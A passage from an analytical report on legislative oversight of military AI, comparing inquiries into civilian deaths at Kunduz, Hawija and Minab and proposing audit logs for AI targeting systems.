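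The Coons and Reed AI bill in the Senate shows how this could happen. It would exempt certain weapons from its legal and review requirements if the defence secretary judges them safer and more reliable than the alternatives and a person supervises them continuously. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress of the intended use, and the exemption would stand if Congress did not object. Germany's simplified procedure for minor missions also treats silence as consent, but there 5 per cent of members can force a debate. If objecting takes a majority, the rule would give little protection when the president's party controls Congress.

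Members can narrow an early approval by naming the enemy, the area and the permitted use, and by making it lapse after a year, much as the Bundestag's mandates do. But yearly renewal can become routine. For AI, it would help to tie renewal to facts such as the share of proposed targets that officers rejected, so that members had something specific to discuss. If that share fell from a fifth to almost nothing in a year, either the software had improved a great deal or the officers had stopped checking, and a committee ought to find out which.

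### Speed or party majorities

A sceptic could say that speed had little to do with Congress's failure to stop the war. Congress knew about the build-up and could have acted before the war began. Republicans held both houses, most of them supported the president, and they voted down the resolutions in March. The Senate rejected another in September, almost seven months into the war, when there had been plenty of time to act. On this view, Congress would have voted the same way in a slower war, but might have stopped even a fast one if the other party had been in control.

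This explains March well. If Congress had needed to approve the war in its first week, the same Republicans would probably have approved it. It explains June less well, because majorities in both houses then voted to end the war, but it continued. By that stage the main obstacle was the rule about which side needs a majority. Under the German Act, the government needs a majority to start a mission and another to extend it. In the United States, the 60-day limit should have put the president in the same position. Once the administration had argued its way round the limit, the president's opponents needed two-thirds of each house to end the war.

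The June vote may overstate how many members wanted to end the war. Because the resolution had no legal force, a Republican could vote for it to please voters who disliked the war, knowing it would change nothing. Some might have voted against a binding measure to bring the ships home. One reason for caution is that the House voted for the war blueprint a day before its second vote against the war.

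Speed and party loyalty also reinforce each other. Once troops are fighting, members who want to stop the war face the charge that they are abandoning the troops. During the July debate Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, read out the names of 18 service members who had died in the war and said that belittling the mission demeaned their service. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that they had died in an illegal war that Americans did not want. A vote before 28 February, when none of them had died, would have been about whether the war was a good idea. A president who can start a large campaign overnight can therefore change what members are voting on before they meet.

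The new Congress will test the sceptic's view from January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. They still won't have enough votes to override a veto. But any new war funding has to pass the House, so a majority there could refuse it without the Senate's agreement or the president's signature, then wait for the Pentagon to use up the money it already has.

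## Whether anyone answers after a strike: Kunduz, Hawija and Minab

A parliament that could not stop a strike can still try to find out what went wrong and who was responsible. Three strikes that killed many civilians are a fair test of how well this works. German officers ordered one near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009, Dutch aircraft carried out another at Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, and American forces hit a school at Minab, Iran, in 2026. Kunduz and Hawija did not involve today's AI, but they are useful cases because parliaments have had years to investigate them and investigators could name and question the people who made the decisions. If accountability fails in those conditions, using software in such decisions is unlikely to make it easier.

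### Kunduz: a minister resigns and a committee investigates

On 3 September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, feared that the fighters would use them as bombs and called in two American jets. He relied on a single informant, who said that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent, and on aerial video that showed people as little more than dark spots. The Germans falsely told the pilots that their troops were in contact with the enemy, and turned down an offer to fly low and scatter the crowd. The bombs killed villagers who had come to collect free fuel. Nobody established the exact number of dead, but Germany later made payments for 91 of them.

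Three weeks before a federal election, defence minister Franz Josef Jung at first said that, according to his information, the bombs had killed only Taliban. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel told the Bundestag that she would regret any innocent deaths and promised a full investigation. Jung became labour minister after the election, and in November his successor, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, called the strike militarily appropriate.

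On 26 November the tabloid *Bild* published details of a German military police report, written soon after the strike, that pointed to civilian deaths. The same day, Guttenberg removed the head of the armed forces, Wolfgang Schneiderhan, and a state secretary, Peter Wichert, saying they had kept reports from him. Schneiderhan disputed this. Jung admitted that he had let the military police report go to NATO without knowing what was in it, and resigned the next day. A week later Guttenberg reversed himself and called the strike inappropriate.

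The defence committee then turned itself into a committee of inquiry, a power that Article 45a of the Basic Law gives to no other permanent committee of the Bundestag. A quarter of its members can oblige it to investigate, so the opposition does not need votes from the governing parties. As a committee of inquiry, it can demand files, summon witnesses and ask a court to penalise those who refuse to testify. Other inquiries normally have to take evidence in public, but the defence committee is exempt, so it was able to hear Klein behind closed doors.

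The majority still controls much of an inquiry. Opposition members wanted Guttenberg to appear in the same session as the two men he had dismissed, so that they could confront each other, but the coalition parties voted this down. The committee reported in October 2011, almost two years after it began, and split along party lines. The coalition's members concluded that the strike was inappropriate in hindsight, but that Klein had acted in good conscience to protect his soldiers. In dissenting opinions, the opposition parties criticised his breaches of NATO's rules and accused the government of misleading the public. Federal prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against Klein, who later became a general.

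A newspaper forced the disclosure, and the resignations came before the inquiry began. The committee contributed a detailed public account that both sides accepted as the basis for their argument. Members agreed on most of what had happened on the sandbank, but not on how to judge it.

### Hawija: four years of silence

Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where Islamic State built car bombs. The explosives stored there caused a far larger blast than planners had expected, killing at least 70 civilians. Within hours, the commander of the Dutch detachment phoned the ministry in The Hague to say that civilians might have died. The American military judged reports of civilian deaths credible that same month. But on 23 June the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that, as far as was known, Dutch forces had not been involved in any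 civilian deaths.

Ministers did not correct the false information for more than four years. In October 2019 the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC disclosed that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, confirmed it a few weeks later. She apologised for the false information and survived a motion of no confidence that most of the opposition supported. Nobody lost office over Hawija. The minister who had misinformed the Dutch House of Representatives had already resigned over a fatal accident in Mali by the time it learned of the Dutch role. The House can force defence ministers out, and its censure led Bijleveld to resign in 2021 over the evacuation from Kabul.

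In May 2020 the Dutch House voted unanimously for an investigation. It could have held its own inquiry, with witnesses under oath, but asked the government to investigate instead. The cabinet appointed an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, which reported in January 2025. The cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) sets out the findings and accepts most of them. Intelligence services had missed the large quantity of explosives, and the American commander knowingly took a risk by bombing a populated area. The Dutch relied entirely on American intelligence and had no intelligence officer or lawyer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar who could have examined it. The commission also found that the cabinet had repeatedly given the House incomplete and incorrect information.

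The commission had asked repeatedly for video that a Dutch F-16 recorded above Hawija the morning after the strike. In November 2022 the ministry replied that staff had judged the images irrelevant and overwritten them. Two months after the commission's report came out, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that an official doubted this account. Three days later the minister, Ruben Brekelmans, telephoned Sorgdrager to say that staff had found the video at an air base.

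Sorgdrager reopened the investigation. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) concluded that officials and soldiers had obstructed its search for the truth and had hindered parliament's oversight of the government to an unacceptable degree. The commission had previously seen only an edited clip lasting 2 minutes and 17 seconds. The full recordings showed that the blast had flattened the industrial zone and destroyed part of a neighbouring residential district. These recordings had been in a searchable archive since November 2024, while the commission was still working on its first report. The reopened inquiry lacked the original interview reports because the commission, following its protocol, had destroyed them four weeks after publishing its first report.

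Two other panels were milder. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), a second commission, under Harm Brouwer, found no sign that anyone had withheld the video on purpose. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving, and thought the video added little for the military at the time because the Americans had better images. This explanation of the loss is plausible, and it does not contradict Sorgdrager's main point, because a false answer misinforms parliament even when it is given by accident.

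The third panel examined the detachment commander. After every use of weapons, Dutch forces send a report to the public prosecutor, who must investigate if there are signs of civilian deaths. The commander reported none, so the prosecutor opened no investigation, and the ministry took eight months to pass on what it had learned. Sorgdrager's commission thought the commander should have recorded his suspicion. The panel found that he had completed the form properly, because commanders reported only what somebody had observed. It checked more than 500 of these forms and found suspected civilian casualties recorded in one. It is hard to blame an officer for following a practice all his colleagues followed, but the practice left the prosecutor with forms that contained almost no information about civilians.

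### What Dutch ministers must now tell parliament

Since 2020 the Dutch defence ministry has had to tell the Dutch House of Representatives within a week when it opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian deaths, and to report the outcome within a month of finishing. It first applied the rule in 2023, to a 2016 strike in Mosul. Since June 2023 it has also had to inform prosecutors without delay. It has published data on its air strikes in Iraq and Syria, opened a contact point for people who believe that Dutch forces killed civilians, and promised a yearly overview of reports that it decided not to pursue.

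These duties are clearer than the German or American ones, but the week begins only when the ministry decides to investigate. The ministry first holds a preliminary inquiry, which it has promised to finish as soon as possible but without a deadline. Sorgdrager's commission wanted ministers to inform parliament of any suspicion at once, in confidence if necessary. That would have covered Hawija, where the suspicion existed within hours.

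The Dutch government informs parliament of a planned mission in an Article 100 letter, named after the article of the constitution. Since 2022 these letters have included a passage on the risk to civilians, and the cabinet has promised to explain in them how far Dutch forces would depend on other countries' intelligence. The letters could also state which targeting software the coalition uses.

### Minab: an unpublished investigation

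On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Public information about the cause comes from press reports and leaks. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. According to Just Security, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

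The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members but delayed a review of the intelligence, according to *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a CNN report carried in The Jerusalem Post. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the document had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections. Crust News is hostile to the administration, but the story fits what followed, as the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, after the 3 November elections. Press coverage up to early December records no release and no hearing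 on the strike, and there is no public sign of a subpoena.

PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the Americans knew within hours that they were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state television and has an obvious interest in the story. The claim is believable because Germany and the Netherlands also had early warnings of civilian deaths, but only the Pentagon's own files could confirm it.

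AI's role is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists reliance on Palantir's system as one of three causes, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, so its headline is stronger than its contents support. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely did what their programmers intended and that people may have been unable to keep up with them. These accounts are compatible, because software can work as designed and still make a disaster more likely by passing an old record to an officer in a hurry.

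Congress could get the report. From January the House's Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The Pentagon could resist in court for months, so a spending condition like the one on Hegseth's travel budget would probably work faster.

### Five measures

| | Kunduz, 2009 | Hawija, 2015 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to public admission | Days for a conditional regret, 12 weeks for the withheld evidence | More than four years | No findings published after nine months |
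| Who compelled disclosure | *Bild*, then the defence committee | NOS and NRC, later *de Volkskrant* | Nobody yet; the details come from leaks |
| Whether records survived | Largely | Yes, but the ministry said key video was gone, and some papers are still missing | Unknown |
| Who lost office | A minister, the head of the armed forces and a state secretary | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is known |
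| What rule changed | No clear new duty to inform parliament | Notice to parliament within a week of an internal investigation | None yet |

Journalists forced the first disclosure in both of the older cases. Parliaments did better at establishing the facts and changing the rules, which took longer. Three senior people lost their posts over Kunduz, but little new law followed. Hawija led to the most detailed rules of the three cases, though nobody lost a post over it. Timing probably explains much of this difference, since Jung was still in the cabinet when the facts became public and Hennis-Plasschaert was not.

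### What AI adds to the difficulty

An investigator at Kunduz could ask Klein what he had seen and why he had believed his informant. With a decision-support system, part of the explanation is in the software and may be gone by the time anyone asks. The platform may have ranked a building highly because of a satellite image, an old database entry and a pattern in phone data, all of which have since changed, so running the same query a year later may not produce the same ranking. A chatbot such as Claude or Grok can also give different answers to the same question on the same day, so investigators need the original output.

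The model itself may have been replaced. Maven was still using Claude when American forces hit the school at Minab, a day after Trump ordered the six-month phase-out. There is no public evidence that Claude had any part in choosing the school, and Amodei said in June that he did not know whether it had, according to The Next Web. If the Pentagon kept to the timetable, it will have removed that version from its networks by the end of August, in the middle of the investigation. Testing what output it would have produced about Minab would then require a saved copy.

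Blame is also harder to divide. If the press accounts are right, the people who should have updated the record share it with the commanders who bypassed the warnings and the officials who cut the civilian-protection staff. The software's makers might share it too, if the platform could have flagged the outdated record and did not. Each can blame the others. The law of war still holds people and states responsible, but a prosecutor has to show what a particular officer knew, and an officer who saw a high-confidence recommendation and no warning may have known very little.

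The Hawija strike involved a version of this problem without any AI. Dutch officers approved a target based on American intelligence they could not examine, and Sorgdrager's commission described their check of the target's legality as a matter of trust. As a precaution, they had the attack moved from nine in the evening to around midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. An officer reviewing a software recommendation is in much the same position, able to adjust the time or the weapon but usually unable to tell whether the software has identified the target correctly.

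### Records that would help

Several of the Senate bills introduced in 2026 would require records. Kelly's covers records of targeting decisions, Gillibrand's requires audit mechanisms for high-consequence AI, and Schiff's would name a commander who answers for each engagement or class of engagements. The House's defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends or influences the use of force and include traceability requirements, though the Pentagon would write the details. Just Security criticises the Senate bills for giving little guidance on what the forces must keep in order to reconstruct a decision. Few require reports on civilian harm or on operators who relied too heavily on the software, and none provides for a review after a strike to which AI contributed. The proposed incident repository might not count an old database entry as a software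 failure.

A useful law would name the contents. For each target that software proposed or ranked, the forces would save:

- the data behind the recommendation, with the date of each image and database entry;
- the output the operator saw, including any score or warning;
- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- who approved the target, when they opened the file, and any objection that somebody raised.

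The dates in the log would matter most in a case like Minab, because an investigator could see in minutes how old the entry for the school was and whether the screen showed its age. The objections matter because press accounts suggest that somebody gave a warning, and the log would show who received it.

The cost of storage is a weak reason not to keep these records. If each record took ten gigabytes, mostly for video, the 17,000 targets of the war's first forty days would need 170 terabytes. Ordinary disks for that would cost a tiny fraction of the price of a cruise missile, though secure storage costs more. Foreign spies would want a complete log of how a country picks its targets, which is a reason to guard it closely and limit who can read it.

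Keeping old models is harder because the supplier owns them. The contract would have to require the supplier to leave a working copy of every version that the forces used in combat. Each copy should remain usable for at least fifteen years, since the missing Hawija video surfaced almost ten years after the strike.

Logs can also mislead. They show that an officer approved a target after forty seconds but not what the officer was thinking, and a minister could use that to blame a captain for a pace the minister had demanded. Investigators would therefore also need the number of staff on duty and the orders that set the pace. Officers might also write their notes with a future inquiry in mind. That is a minor drawback, and the software would record most of the important items automatically, without relying on officers to be candid or, as the Dutch forms did, to decide what counts as a fact.

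Someone outside the unit that carried out the strike should hold a second copy of the log. The Dutch prosecutor already receives a report after each use of weapons and could receive the log with it. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general could hold the copy, but the president can dismiss that official, so giving it to GAO would be safer. A ban on deletion should take effect as soon as anyone, including an ally or a newspaper, credibly reports civilian deaths. In 2019 the German defence committee was again using its inquiry powers, this time to investigate consultants' contracts, when it learned that the ministry had wiped former minister Ursula von der Leyen's phone, which members had requested as evidence.
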